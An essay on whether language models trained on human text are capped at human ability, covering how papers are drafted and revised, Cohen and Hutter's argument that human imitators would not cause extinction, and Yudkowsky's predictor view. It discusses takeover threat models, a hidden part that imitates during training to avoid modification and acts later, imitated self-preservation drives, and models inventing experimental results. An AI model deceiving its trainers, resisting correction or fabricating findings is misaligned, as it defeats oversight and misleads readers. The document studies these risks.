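# Jointly written, edited and slowly written training text, and the human ceiling on imitation

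## The human ceiling argument and how training text is made

The human ceiling argument is the claim that a language model trained on human writing can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text before it, and developers train such programs on large collections of books, articles, web pages and computer code. The phrase "the humans who wrote it" causes a problem for the argument, because much of the writing in those collections has several authors and went through many drafts over months, rather than being typed straight through from the first word to the last.

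### Predicting the next word

The pieces of text, called tokens, are words or parts of words. *Process vs. Product* explains how training on them works. Developers start with a network whose internal connections have random strengths and feed it the opening of some text, say "The capital of France is". The untrained network produces a random answer, such as "toaster" in the essay's example. The training procedure then adjusts the connections so that "Paris" becomes more probable and everything else less so. After trillions of repetitions on different text, the network gives sensible probabilities even for passages it wasn't trained on. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text.

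In next-token prediction, the target is whatever token comes next in the training text. The procedure never checks whether a continuation is true or clever.

The models people use go through more training after this stage. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe all the leading language models as reinforcement-learning agents, meaning systems that learn by trial and reward. In their description, a penalty keeps these systems close to a purely predictive "base policy", which is what the ceiling argument is about.

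### The argument

The argument comes from imitation learning, a branch of machine learning older than today's language models. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define it as acquiring a policy, or rule for choosing actions, by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, which they call the expert. A more general term is demonstrator, which means the person, group or process whose behaviour the learner has to reproduce. In the standard case, the learner gets a list of situations, each paired with the action the demonstrator took. Language modelling fits this pattern if the text so far is the situation and the next token is the action.

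Can an imitator beat its demonstrator? Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call this a common point of confusion and answer that, in general, the design doesn't aim at it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) contains an early statement of the limit in a safety context: even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the word "ceiling" itself, and adds that a learner which takes the expert's competence for granted will copy the expert's mistakes too. Applied to language models, the reasoning goes like this:

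1. Training pushes the model only towards matching its demonstrators.
2. The demonstrators are humans.
3. So training gives the model no push towards doing anything better than humans do it.

Step 3 is a weaker claim than "the model can't do better", because training may still produce abilities it doesn't aim at. The 2018 paper mentions that an imitator can carry out human action sequences faster and more reliably, because it smooths out the inconsistencies in human behaviour. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also makes the weaker claim, finding "no reason to believe" that pure imitation would go beyond the people imitated. It also distinguishes imitating people from predicting them. A predictor could describe what an abler person, unlike anyone in its data, would write, if it had grounds to expect such a person to exist. Its limit would therefore be the ability of conceivable humans,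 not just actual ones.

Step 2 is also ambiguous, because "humans" can mean any one human or all of them together. The definition of the expert as one or more agents allows both readings.

The word "ceiling" also covers two separate claims. A ceiling on skill means that the imitator can do nothing better than its demonstrator. A ceiling on conduct means that the imitator won't do things its demonstrator wouldn't do. A model that imitates an honest bookkeeper might add up columns with fewer mistakes than the bookkeeper makes, which breaks the ceiling on skill, and still never forge an invoice. Or it might be worse at sums and forge an invoice in some odd situation that the training data never covered. Evidence against one ceiling therefore doesn't refute the other. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitators of humans would very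 likely not cause human extinction. Their argument relies on a ceiling on conduct and doesn't need one on skill.

### One paper, from notes to print

Following a single document helps show who or what the demonstrator is. A scientific paper begins as notebooks, failed runs and conversations, and writing guides tell authors to plan before they write any prose. *Ten simple rules for structuring papers* suggests an outline with one informal sentence for each planned paragraph. Montagnes, Montagnes and Yang (2021), in *Finding your scientific story by writing backwards*, advise authors to settle their main conclusions first and try them out on colleagues, students and family. Training collections include the conclusions but almost none of the notebooks, failed runs, outlines and conversations behind them.

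There are good records of the next stage, drafting. In *ScholaWrite*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2025) logged the keystrokes behind five computer science papers over four months. The writers added 118,960 words and deleted 62,679, or roughly one word deleted for every two added. In 57% of working sessions they mixed three or more kinds of activity, such as writing new sentences, moving old ones and fixing references. Many of the edits are tiny. In one, a writer replaces "believe" with "posit", and the published paper shows no sign of the change. Even this log is incomplete, since it covers only what happened inside the editing program and misses outlines on paper and ideas the writers had elsewhere.

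Lo Sardo, Gravino and colleagues (2023), in *Exploitation and exploration in text evolution*, measured how much writers produce and then discard. They had 61 junior researchers each write an essay during a workshop of two to four days, while software saved a version every few minutes. For each version, they counted the character edits separating it from the first version and from the last, and compared the total with the number separating the first version from the last. The two figures would be equal for a writer who never discarded anything. On average, the gap was largest around the middle of the process, when 40% of the work so far would not survive into the final version. Writers also made edits throughout the essay instead of working steadily from front to back. These were short essays by single authors, so the 40% figure may not hold for other writing, but the deletions in ScholaWrite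 fit the same pattern.

Other people then work on the text. *Intellectual contributions meriting authorship*, a survey of highly cited researchers, distinguishes five writing jobs on a paper: drafting it, commenting on the science, correcting the language, proofreading with substantial suggestions, and answering reviewers and editors. Different people may do each job, and the largest ScholaWrite project had 18 authors. Reviewers ask for changes, a copy-editor revises the wording, and the journal publishes one version under a list of names. The training data include that list but usually no record of who wrote which sentence, and they include the reviewers' objections only if the journal prints them. Some traces of the process survive, for instance where authors post successive versions of a preprint, but Lo Sardo and colleagues note that training data generally consist of finished texts and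 that records of how individual texts evolved are scarce.

### Authors, revision, time and selection

The finished paper differs from one person's real-time typing in three ways that are easy to confuse: several people worked on it, they revised it, and they took a long time over it. Any of these can occur without the others. A meeting transcript has many authors and no revision. A poem may have one author and forty drafts. A correspondence chess player can think alone for three days and then write down a single move that can't be taken back.

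Joint authorship, revision and elapsed time also bear on the ceiling argument in different ways. If a group can write what none of its members could, then joint authorship changes who the demonstrator is. Revision affects what the demonstrator did, because the order of the words on the page no longer matches the order of the actions that put them there. Elapsed time raises the question of how much thought lies behind each word, even when a text has only one author.

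Selection keeps or rejects whole texts without changing them. Montagnes and colleagues write that journals often reject manuscripts solely because of poor methods. Normando (2014), a journal's editor-in-chief, reports in *Writing a scientific paper* having seen excellent papers get lost through poor writing, so selection also removes some good science. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a field's drafts are sound, and that journals print 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the flawed ones. Then about 82% of the printed papers are sound. A model that imitated the journals would be imitating a more reliable source than the scientists who write for them, even though no scientist had improved.

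### The hidden writing process

A little notation makes the situation precise. Let $x$ be a finished text and $z$ the writing process behind it, most of it unrecorded. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, who go on to train models on inferred thoughts, treat web text as the compressed outcome of a much wordier human thought process. They write the joint probability of the two as $p(z,x) = p(z)\,p(x \mid z)$. Their $z$ stands for thoughts, but the equation holds just as well if $z$ takes in experiments, deleted drafts, co-authors and reviewers. The training data contain $x$ without $z$, so the distribution on offer is

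$$p(x) = \sum_z p(z)\,p(x \mid z).$$

The probability of a text is the sum, over every process that could have led to it, of the probability of that process multiplied by the probability that it would end in exactly this text. The sum needs no extra term for selection, provided that the probabilities refer to texts that made it into the collection.

A language model gets at $p(x)$ one token at a time. The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Next-token prediction trains the network on those factors, p(next word | earlier words). With the hidden process written back in, each factor is

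$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_z p(z \mid x_{<t})\,p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z),$$

where $x_t$ is the next token and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. An ideal predictor averages over all the histories that could lie behind the words so far, and gives more weight to the likelier ones. (A real network approximates the answer and never carries out the sum.) The author was inside one of those histories and knew which.

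Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, have a toy example in which the difference is easy to see. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with even odds as to which is which. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box every time. Now train a predictor on records of the expert's choices that leave out the tip. The expert opened each box half the time, so the correct prediction is

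$$P(a) = \sum_\theta P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $a$ is the chosen box and $\theta$ the location of the prize. As a forecast this can't be improved on. As a way of choosing boxes it's a coin flip, and the expert never flipped a coin.

The problem gets worse once the model acts on its own predictions. In the records, the box the expert opened always had the prize in it. So a model that picks box 1 at random, and then predicts what is inside, will predict the prize with certainty, when the true chance is one half. The model treats its own guess as if it were the expert's choice, an error Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion.

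### Writing order and reading order

Abstracts of scientific papers have the box problem too, because they come early in the paper but are often written near the end. In a survey by Shiely, Gallagher and Millar (2024), *How, and why, science and health researchers read scientific (IMRAD) papers*, 98.6% of 139 researchers read the abstract first. A program that predicts the text from start to finish also predicts the abstract early. Montagnes and colleagues recommend writing the results first, then the methods, discussion, introduction, abstract and title. *Approaching the Blank Document*, a guide for trainees, also recommends leaving the abstract until revision is well under way.

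Not everyone follows this advice. *Building research capacity among health care professionals in LMICs* (Datta, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 61 participants in a research-methods course, in which 41% said they usually write the introduction first, 30% the abstract and only 5% the results. Many of them were clinicians early in their careers, and experienced authors may answer differently. The order matters little for the argument, which only requires an author who knows things that the preceding words don't contain. Someone who drafts the abstract first has usually done the study already, and can revise the abstract later.

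Suppose an abstract includes the sentence "The new method cut errors by 12%". The author took the 12 from a table of results. A model predicting that number has only the title and perhaps two sentences of context, so the best it can do is spread its probability over 5, 8, 12, 30 and other plausible figures. If the model is writing the paper itself, it generates the 12 first and the results section then has to agree with the abstract, whereas in the real paper the abstract had to agree with the results. As in the frog example, a guess replaces a report from someone who had seen the data, and the rest of the text builds on that guess.

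*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) defines both imitators and demonstrators as policies for picking actions given past interactions with the environment. An author's past interactions include the experiment, the abandoned drafts and the reviewers' complaints, but the conditional p(next word | earlier words) depends only on the earlier words. The conditional is a policy, since it is a rule for picking words, but it isn't any one author's policy or that of the whole team, because none of them picked words based only on the earlier ones.

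This matters more in some parts of a document than in others. Ortega and colleagues point out that the delusion has less effect where the observations are rich enough to identify the task. By the discussion section, most of what a paper's authors knew about their results is already on the page, and the prediction may come close to what an informed author would write next. The prediction is much further from that at the start of the abstract, where little of this information has appeared.

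Step 2 of the ceiling argument is true in the sense that humans wrote the text. But "no better than its demonstrator" sets a definite limit only once someone chooses which demonstrator to use. For edited prose, there are several options, such as a typical author working alone or the full team with its months of work.

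## The view that an imitator of humans stays within human bounds

Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitators very likely wouldn't cause human extinction, and they consider the simplest case, in which the demonstrator is a human being. They make the argument because they want governments to restrict AI agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible. They don't want that effort delayed by a dispute over imitation learners, which they consider much safer.

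### The argument from human history

The core of the case is short:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, to the point of making everyone else defenceless.
2. Very few humans who did so would then accept human extinction.
3. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, on both counts, and easy to tell from one.
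4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.
5. So it very likely won't do this.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Training pushes the learner towards being indistinguishable from humans, so a more advanced learner should be harder to tell from a human and further from anything as inhuman as step 3 describes. By contrast, a system trained to collect reward becomes more worrying as it becomes more capable, because it finds more unintended ways of getting reward.

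Cohen and Hutter say this argument puts the burden on anyone who expects the opposite, but they don't call it a proof. They go through six attempts to meet that burden. In most of these, some part of the learner acquires a goal and takes control of the output. One attempt, which they trace to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, starts from the claim that good prediction requires choosing what to think about. The learner would therefore contain a part that pursues accuracy, and that part would realize that controlling the world would help. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part has no reason to think it can affect the world. None of its choices has ever had a visible effect outside the computation before the computation finished, and nothing that happens afterwards matters to its goal. A hypothesis in which its choices affect only the computation fits all its experience and is simpler than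 one in which they also affect the world.

In another story, the hidden part imitates humans during training only to avoid being changed, and plans to act later. During training, such a part would only approve the work of whatever does the imitating, and "a rock could do that". Cohen and Hutter expect further training to replace it with something that always approves. They say this argument isn't conclusive because it depends on how developers build the network.

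### Hours spent on a paper's wording

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, raises the objection most relevant to edited text. He argues that "do X as well as possible" is often a simpler description than "do X as a human would", so a learner that sees humans doing something very well might settle on the simpler description and do X as well as possible, by whatever means. Edited prose seems likely to encourage this mistake, because revision removes many of the slips that mark a text as human.

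Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to explain all of its data, and that "human in most places, optimal in a few" is a cumbersome explanation. They also deny that the data contain any optimal behaviour in the dangerous sense. Even very thorough effort, such as agonising for hours over the language of a paper, is easy to distinguish from planning to take over the world just to be sure of the result.

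This reply works against Krueger's objection. But a model that wrote better than any human while taking over nothing would fall between a careful human writer and an optimiser without limits. The reply also doesn't address the absence from the training data of the hours people spent writing and editing the text. The model has to produce the finished wording without those hours, and opponents of this view press hardest on whether that takes more than human skill.

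One of their other replies does use a ceiling on skill. The essayist Gwern Branwen imagined a model that comes to believe it is the AI in a story about an AI takeover, and follows the plot. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human writing such a story doesn't know how to take over the world, so the text would narrate a takeover without containing a plan that works. This is convincing for a single novelist, but less so if the model can make better plans than any novelist, which the five-step argument never rules out. In the same passage, they describe the training data as the next word a human writes given the words already written, which is wrong for edited documents.

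### A theorem about unlikely events

A formal result stands behind the informal argument. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues study an imitator that can ask its demonstrator for help. It starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each is a rule that gives probabilities for the next action based on everything that has happened so far, and each has a starting weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator updates the weights. It then keeps a set of leading candidates, whose size depends on a number $\alpha$ (a smaller $\alpha$ keeps more of them), and gives each action the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives it:

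$$\pi^{i}(a \mid h_{<t}) = \min_{\pi' \in \text{leading set}} \pi'(a \mid h_{<t}),$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$. When the candidates disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, the imitator hands the decision to the demonstrator.

The safety property follows from taking the minimum. As long as the true demonstrator is in the leading set, the imitator acting by itself is never more likely to choose an action than the demonstrator would be, so it never does anything the demonstrator would never do.

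Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, and an imitator with about half a million candidate models of the agent. At one point, the leading candidates assigned one recommendation probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator used the lowest, 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or roughly once in every 25 recommendations, and no client quit.

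The main theorem extends the property from single actions to whole courses of events. Let $B$ be a bad event within the first $t$ steps and $p$ its probability if the demonstrator had acted throughout. Then the probability of $B$ under the imitator is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log \dfrac{t^2 s}{27p} - c\right)^3},$$

provided that the true demonstrator never drops out of the leading set. Here $s$ grows with the number of possible actions and as $\alpha$ shrinks, and $c$ is a smaller correction that also depends on $p$. As $p$ goes to zero, so does the bound, but extremely slowly. With the travel agent's numbers and equal starting weights, $s$ is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. Even for a single step, the bound then drops below 1 only if $p$, written as a decimal, begins with more than ten quadrillion zeros. The theorem is therefore informative about things the demonstrator would never do,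 and says almost nothing about things it would do once in a million years. (The imitator in the example behaved far better than the bound requires.) For an argument about extinction, "never" may be enough.

The result depends on several conditions. The demonstrator must choose each action from a history the imitator can also see, and must be available for questions. The true demonstrator must be among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues admit is infeasible in many settings. The world must respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Someone must also set $\alpha$ well below the true demonstrator's starting weight, which nobody knows in advance.

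### Finished documents as demonstrations

A collection of finished documents doesn't meet the condition about a shared history. In the example of the prize and the frog, the expert has zero probability of opening the frog's box, but the predictor that never got the tip gives it a probability of one half. The theorem was supposed to exclude this outcome. The example doesn't contradict the theorem, because no rule based on the records alone is the expert's rule, so the expert isn't on the list of candidates.

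A model that guesses the number in an abstract is making up a result, which an honest author would never do. This is a small breach of the ceiling on conduct, and it happens without any hidden goal.

The condition that the imitator can ask the demonstrator for help fails as well. The people who wrote a published paper are no longer available to answer, and the question would be odd anyway, because they would have to give the next word in the abstract of a study they never ran. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the imitator that asks for help is intractable as defined and that no leading language model uses anything like it. An ordinary Bayesian imitator, which can't ask, has to give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because it doesn't know enough to rule them out.

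Next-token training does little to remove the last of the probability that a model puts on words no author would write at a given point in a text. If this share is $\varepsilon$, it adds $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$, or about $\varepsilon$, to the loss per word. A share of one in a thousand adds only 0.001, but a model that samples a thousand words at that rate has a 63% chance of producing at least one such word. Training therefore pushes a model towards being indistinguishable from human authors on average, but pushes much less strongly against rare behaviour.

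Further training can make an imitator's rare behaviour common. Cohen and colleagues took Mixtral, an openly available language model, and trained a copy by trial and reward to play a teacher. The more positive a simulated student's replies sounded, the more reward the copy received. A limit kept it statistically close to the original. When the teacher says nothing, the student tends to say nothing back, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns half the maximum reward. The copy shifted a long way towards silence under the tighter of two limits, and almost completely under the looser one. The tighter limit allows roughly what the original would do in one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps ignoring a student in even one in 22,000 real transcripts, so the copy had stayed close to the original model while behaving unlike humans. Silence is harmless,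 but the developers of today's leading models use the same kind of limit.

A defender of this view could treat the collection of text itself as the demonstrator, as if a scribe had written it all by picking each word from the earlier words alone. The theorem can then apply to the scribe, if someone is available to answer as the scribe would. But the scribe invents results, and human history is no evidence of what such a writer would never do. A defender could also collect better demonstrations, such as keystroke logs, though even these are incomplete.

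I think the best answer is to do without the theorem.

The five-step argument depends only on whether someone could tell the imitator's behaviour from a human's, and a judge can compare finished documents as easily as keystrokes. Causing human extinction would look no more like human behaviour if the training documents were written out of order, for example with the abstract last.

### Teams and organisations in place of individuals

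The five steps are stated for "any human", but much of the training text comes from groups. Cohen and colleagues' formal work already allows the trusted demonstrator to be "randomly sampled humans", whom they trust only to avoid the particular outcomes at issue. But random individuals taking turns are not a team, so each premise needs to be checked with "team or organisation" in place of "human".

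Step 1 stays true, because no organisation has gained total control over humanity either, but it is weaker evidence of restraint. In a discussion of Cohen and Hutter's preprint on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that no human has taken total control because none has been able to, so we can't infer from this who would if they could. A defender replied that very few people want that much power, that humans usually gain power gradually, and that there would be many imitators to keep each other in check. The commenter still disagreed, and would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted ten trillion dollars without others' broad consent, if they could get and spend it.

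The objection is harder to answer for organisations. Empires have conquered as much as they could reach, and distance, lack of money or another army usually stopped them. This suggests that at least some groups were willing to go further but unable to.

Step 2 holds up better, since an organisation that let humanity die out would lose its own members. For one person, the premise is about what that person wants, but for a group it also has to cover how the group makes decisions. This is because a group can produce a result that none of its members wants, as when two states each arm themselves out of fear of the other and end up at war.

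Step 3 holds if the first two steps do. Step 4 becomes less certain, because the training data contain a team's documents but very little of its meetings, votes and vetoes. A model could reproduce a committee's reports perfectly without learning much about how the committee stops a reckless member. The restated argument still gives a reason to expect no extinction, but it relies mostly on step 2, while the original could rely on both steps 2 and 4.

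### Conduct limits that leave skill free

The five steps put no ceiling on skill, so people who hold the view can accept that an imitator may write better than any human. Cohen has gone further in other work. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* aims at "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" from an agent tied to a cautious imitator. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Cohen co-wrote, rejects the idea that imitation caps ability at the human level, on the grounds that developers train models on almost all sources of text rather than on a single person.

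Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, prove that one of the two ceilings can hold without the other. Their agent seeks reward and isn't an imitator, but it has several mentors, who may be humans or trusted AI systems. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, while its starting beliefs allow for a huge loss. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore expects little gain from trying anything new and still sees a risk of that loss. When its expected reward falls below a threshold, it hands control to a mentor. It also lets a mentor act for a while at random, increasingly rare moments, so that it can learn. In the long run, the agent matches or beats the best mentor at almost every step. Yet its own optimising never causes a simple kind of event, meaning one that a short program can recognise, before a mentor has caused it.

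The agent has to keep up with the best of its mentors, so an extra mentor can only raise the standard of skill. But the agent is barred only from what all of them avoid, so one reckless mentor can make it free to do things the rest would never try. If language models work at all similarly, training on text by millions of authors gives them a lot of skill but little restraint. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes the related point that a prompt can evoke a very specific type of person, not necessarily a benevolent one.

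Cohen's more recent work emphasizes this danger more. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, including Cohen, 2026) states that training on human text "plausibly leads to imitating human drives", including self-preservation. The paper proposes a predictor that learns from relabelled data. A sentence X from a website is relabelled as "this author wrote X", and the system separately estimates whether X is true, so that it learns to explain what people write instead of continuing it.

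This is compatible with the 2025 argument, which concerns extinction and not every kind of harm. But Bengio and colleagues also warn that human-like drives could be dangerous in combination with superhuman capabilities, so the concession about skill matters more than it seems to. A model that beats any team only at polishing abstracts has little extra power to act on the ambitions it imitates. If the extra skill extends to persuasion or strategy, the forum commenter's objection applies again, because history records only what people did with human abilities, and nobody has seen what they would do with greater ones.

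## The view that the limit is the authorship process, or nothing human

People who reject the human ceiling on skill usually make one of two claims, and often conflate them. The process claim is that a model imitates the whole process that produced a text, including all the people and months of work involved, so its limit is whatever that process can achieve. The no-limit claim is that prediction has no human limit, because a text can be harder to predict than it was to write.

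The process claim still leaves a human ceiling, but raises it from what one person can write at a keyboard to what a team can produce with a laboratory and a year of work. Under the no-limit claim, there would be no human ceiling even if a single person had typed every text in the training data without pausing. Text that was slow to write isn't always hard to predict. Lawyers may spend weeks on a software licence, but a model that has seen ten thousand copies can predict every word of it.

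### Slow writing and fast prediction

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, points out that people crafted much of the text on the internet over hours or days. A GPT, the kind of language model behind ChatGPT, is trained to predict the same text on the fly, with a fixed amount of computation for each word. Yudkowsky's example is a rap battle, which a person can take an hour to write.

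Suppose the rapper thinks of the punchline first and then goes back to plant the set-up four lines earlier. The model meets the set-up first. To predict it well, the model has to work out that a punchline of that sort is coming, and it has only the time it takes to produce one word. (How much work a network can fit into that time is a question for measurement.)

Rap is an awkward example because some people can improvise it live, as Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, remarked in a comment. A scientific paper with eighteen authors is a better example because nobody improvises one. A model that predicted every part of such a paper well would need the knowledge of its chemist, its statistician and its copy-editor.

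For a perfect imitator, it's possible to say exactly what matching the process means. Suppose the probability $q(x)$ that a model gives to each text equals the probability $p(x)$ that the processes behind the training data would produce it. Let $f(x)$ be any score that a reader could work out from the text alone, such as the number of spelling mistakes or whether a proof is valid. Then

$$\sum_x q(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x),$$

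so the texts that the model samples score, on average, exactly as well as the texts it learned from. It writes as well as whole teams do, which is better than most people can manage alone, but no better than the teams. For a perfect imitator that writes by sampling, the process claim is therefore correct, and the process is a ceiling as well as a target.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, titotal, made a similar point about chess. titotal argued that a very advanced GPT trained only on human games would model how someone like Magnus Carlsen plays on a good day, and that Stockfish, a chess program built to win, would still easily beat it. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, suggested a way round this. If the game records name the winner before they list the moves, a user can start a record by stating that White wins, and a good enough predictor might then play White at a superhuman level. The equation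 allows for this because it covers only the average over all texts, and a well-chosen prompt can pick out texts far above that average. titotal replied that the model would still be matching patterns in human games.

### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky's larger claim is that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than the author. He supposes that somewhere on the internet there is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list chose the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A predictor reads the product first and has to find the primes, which is so hard for large numbers that common forms of encryption have long relied on the difficulty. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage it, but he uses the list to show that predicting a text can be harder than producing it.

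More ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses the example of doctors' notes to argue against the idea that the smartest author sets the ceiling. A doctor can copy a test result from the laboratory's report, while a predictor has to infer it from the symptoms written above. Yudkowsky mentions news stories and the results sections of scientific papers, where perhaps no human could have foreseen what the next sentence reports.

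Yudkowsky treats human mistakes in the same way. A person can make a slip without understanding it, but a predictor is more accurate if it has learned which slips that person tends to make. He compares such a predictor to an actress who knows a man well enough to reproduce his errors when she plays him, though she may not be error-prone herself.

Yudkowsky considered generating a realistic text easier than predicting a particular one. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that finishing a text someone else has begun, so that the result looks human, is harder still than predicting it. The list of primes shows why generation isn't always easier. A model that starts its own line can pick two small primes and multiply them, but if a user supplies a large product, the model has to factor it to continue convincingly.

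*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives an example about the planet Mars that involves no teams, drafts or deadlines. In the late 1500s, the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets night after night but never found the laws behind them. Johannes Kepler later used Brahe's records to discover that planets move in ellipses, which helped Newton develop his theory of gravitation.

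If an AI had only texts from up to 1601 and had to predict each number in Brahe's journal, its error would be lower the better it could predict where Mars would be. Training would therefore strengthen any part of the network that could calculate when Mars would seem to stop and move backwards across the sky. Brahe could measure a position with his instruments and write it down without any theory, but the AI would have to calculate it because it can't observe the sky.

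The example shows that training can reward forecasts better than any the author could make. It's weaker evidence that the AI would discover the law. A network might fit the cycles of Mars closely without representing anything like an ellipse or a force, as ancient astronomers did by combining circles. The site mentions studies in which language models trained on orbital paths failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. It also distinguishes the question of what is possible in principle from the question of whether present architectures, training methods and data are enough.

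Cleo Nardo, who wrote a short post on the subject before Yudkowsky did, suggests regarding the entire universe as the author of the text, with humans as the parts that touch the keyboard, because what people typed depended on the world around them. For instance, internet text includes games that Stockfish played against itself. Predicting those moves well takes chess skill at Stockfish's level, even though a human posted them. Nardo argues only that human authorship of the text doesn't rule out a language model learning to play that well, and doesn't predict that one will.

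The Stockfish and Mars examples raise different problems for the ceiling argument. The premise that the demonstrators are humans is false for the Stockfish games, and a model that sampled perfectly from them would play superhuman chess. The premise is true for Brahe's journal. A perfect sampler would write entries as Brahe did, including his measurement errors, but it would make predictions that he could not.

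The pseudonymous writer janus had gone further in *Simulators*, a 2022 essay on the website of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Older work on imitation assumed that a model copies one agent, whose ability sets the limit. janus puts the limit at "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", meaning that a model can learn whatever the examples in its data imply together, including things that no single example contains. janus's counterexample to the older assumption is the Decision Transformer, a system trained on sequences of random actions and the rewards they earned. When asked to continue a sequence that ends in a high reward, it performed as well as the best methods of its kind, although it had not been trained on a skilled player's actions. janus adds that extracting such knowledge may not be easy.

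If janus is right, the limit on prediction is how much information the earlier words and the rest of the training data provide about the next word. That limit isn't a human one, but it can still be severe.

### A finding and a proof

Suppose a three-month study ends with a paper whose abstract reports either A or B. All the evidence available before the study makes A 60% likely, and studies of this kind always reach the right answer. A perfect predictor that has read everything up to the word that reveals the result gives A a probability of 60%.

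More intelligence won't improve on this. Under the usual training penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual word, a prediction of 0.6 costs 0.67 on average. A bolder predictor that said 0.9 would pay 0.98. (If the field had misread its own evidence, a smarter predictor might see that the true figure was 0.8. Here, 60% is what the evidence really supports.)

When the perfect predictor writes the paper itself, it has to guess, as with the 12% cut in errors. It picks A with probability 0.6 and B otherwise, and fits the rest of the paper to its choice. Say it picks A. A real abstract reporting A would take a reader from 60% confidence to certainty. For the model's abstract, the calculation is

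$$P(A \text{ true} \mid \text{model writes } A) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.6}{0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = 0.6.$$

The model would have been just as likely to write "A" if B were true, so the paper isn't evidence for A over B.

Across a thousand separate questions like this, the real papers and the model's papers each report A about 600 times. All the real papers are right, but only about 520 of the model's are. Nobody could tell the two sets apart without running the studies. This gap is consistent with the equation above, because the truth of a finding isn't a score that a reader can work out from the text.

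janus saw a related danger in asking a model to write a future article that solves a hard problem. The order of a finished article is probably a poor order for working out the answer, and a premature attempt at an answer can turn everything after it into rationalization.

A mathematics paper may also take three months to write and state its result before giving the reasons. Suppose 95% of the proofs in the training data are valid (the figure is invented). A competent reader can check a proof from the page alone. If only half of the model's proofs were valid, such a reader could tell its papers from the real ones, so it wouldn't be a perfect imitator. A perfect imitator's proofs would have to be valid 95% of the time, for theorems as difficult and as new as those in the data.

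The order of the text makes imitation harder. The model has to state a theorem before proving it, and a false theorem has no valid proof. It must therefore avoid false statements about as reliably as mathematicians do after months of work. The model still has to do that work, and may have to do much of it before the proof begins. But perfect imitation would not raise the share of valid proofs to 96%.

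Shlomi's comment extends this to an extreme case. He argued that if a text recorded each step of a computation in order, a predictor of the text couldn't end up better than the computation. But texts often give outcomes before the details that led to them. For example, a document might print the output of a logic circuit and then the input that produced it. Running the circuit is quick, but finding an input that produces a given output may take an enormous search. A perfect predictor of such documents could solve a huge class of problems whose answers are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. Shlomi thought the limits of training and hardware, not the training objective, would stop any real model from doing this.

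A perfect imitator has to redo slow work when the result can be checked against the page or other texts. This includes the work behind proofs, calculations, working code, the rhymes in a rap battle, and an argument that stays consistent for thirty pages. The imitator also has to summarize earlier papers as accurately as their readers did, if those papers are in the training data. But when the slow work consisted of learning something from the world, by running an experiment, interviewing a witness or searching an archive, the imitator can only invent the result, unless it can be predicted from earlier text. Brahe's next entry can mostly be predicted this way, because Mars moves regularly.

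Most documents combine work that can be checked from the text with findings that come from outside it. Suppose a reviewer asks for a tighter argument and one more experiment. The imitator has to match the tighter argument in full, but it can make up the experiment. If the paper prints its raw data, the averages must agree with the data, even though the data are fictional. Joint authorship and revision mostly contribute checkable work, such as clearer structure, fewer mistakes and better wording. The claim that the authorship process sets the limit is therefore strong for reasoning and polish but weak for discovery.

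### What a real model learns from an impossible task

The perfect predictor is hypothetical, and the leading criticism of Yudkowsky's post is about how real models differ from it. Kulveit wrote this criticism the day after the post appeared. He agreed that predicting internet text doesn't cap learning at the human level, but he disputed Yudkowsky's argument for that conclusion, in particular the statement that the task of a GPT is harder than "being an actual human".

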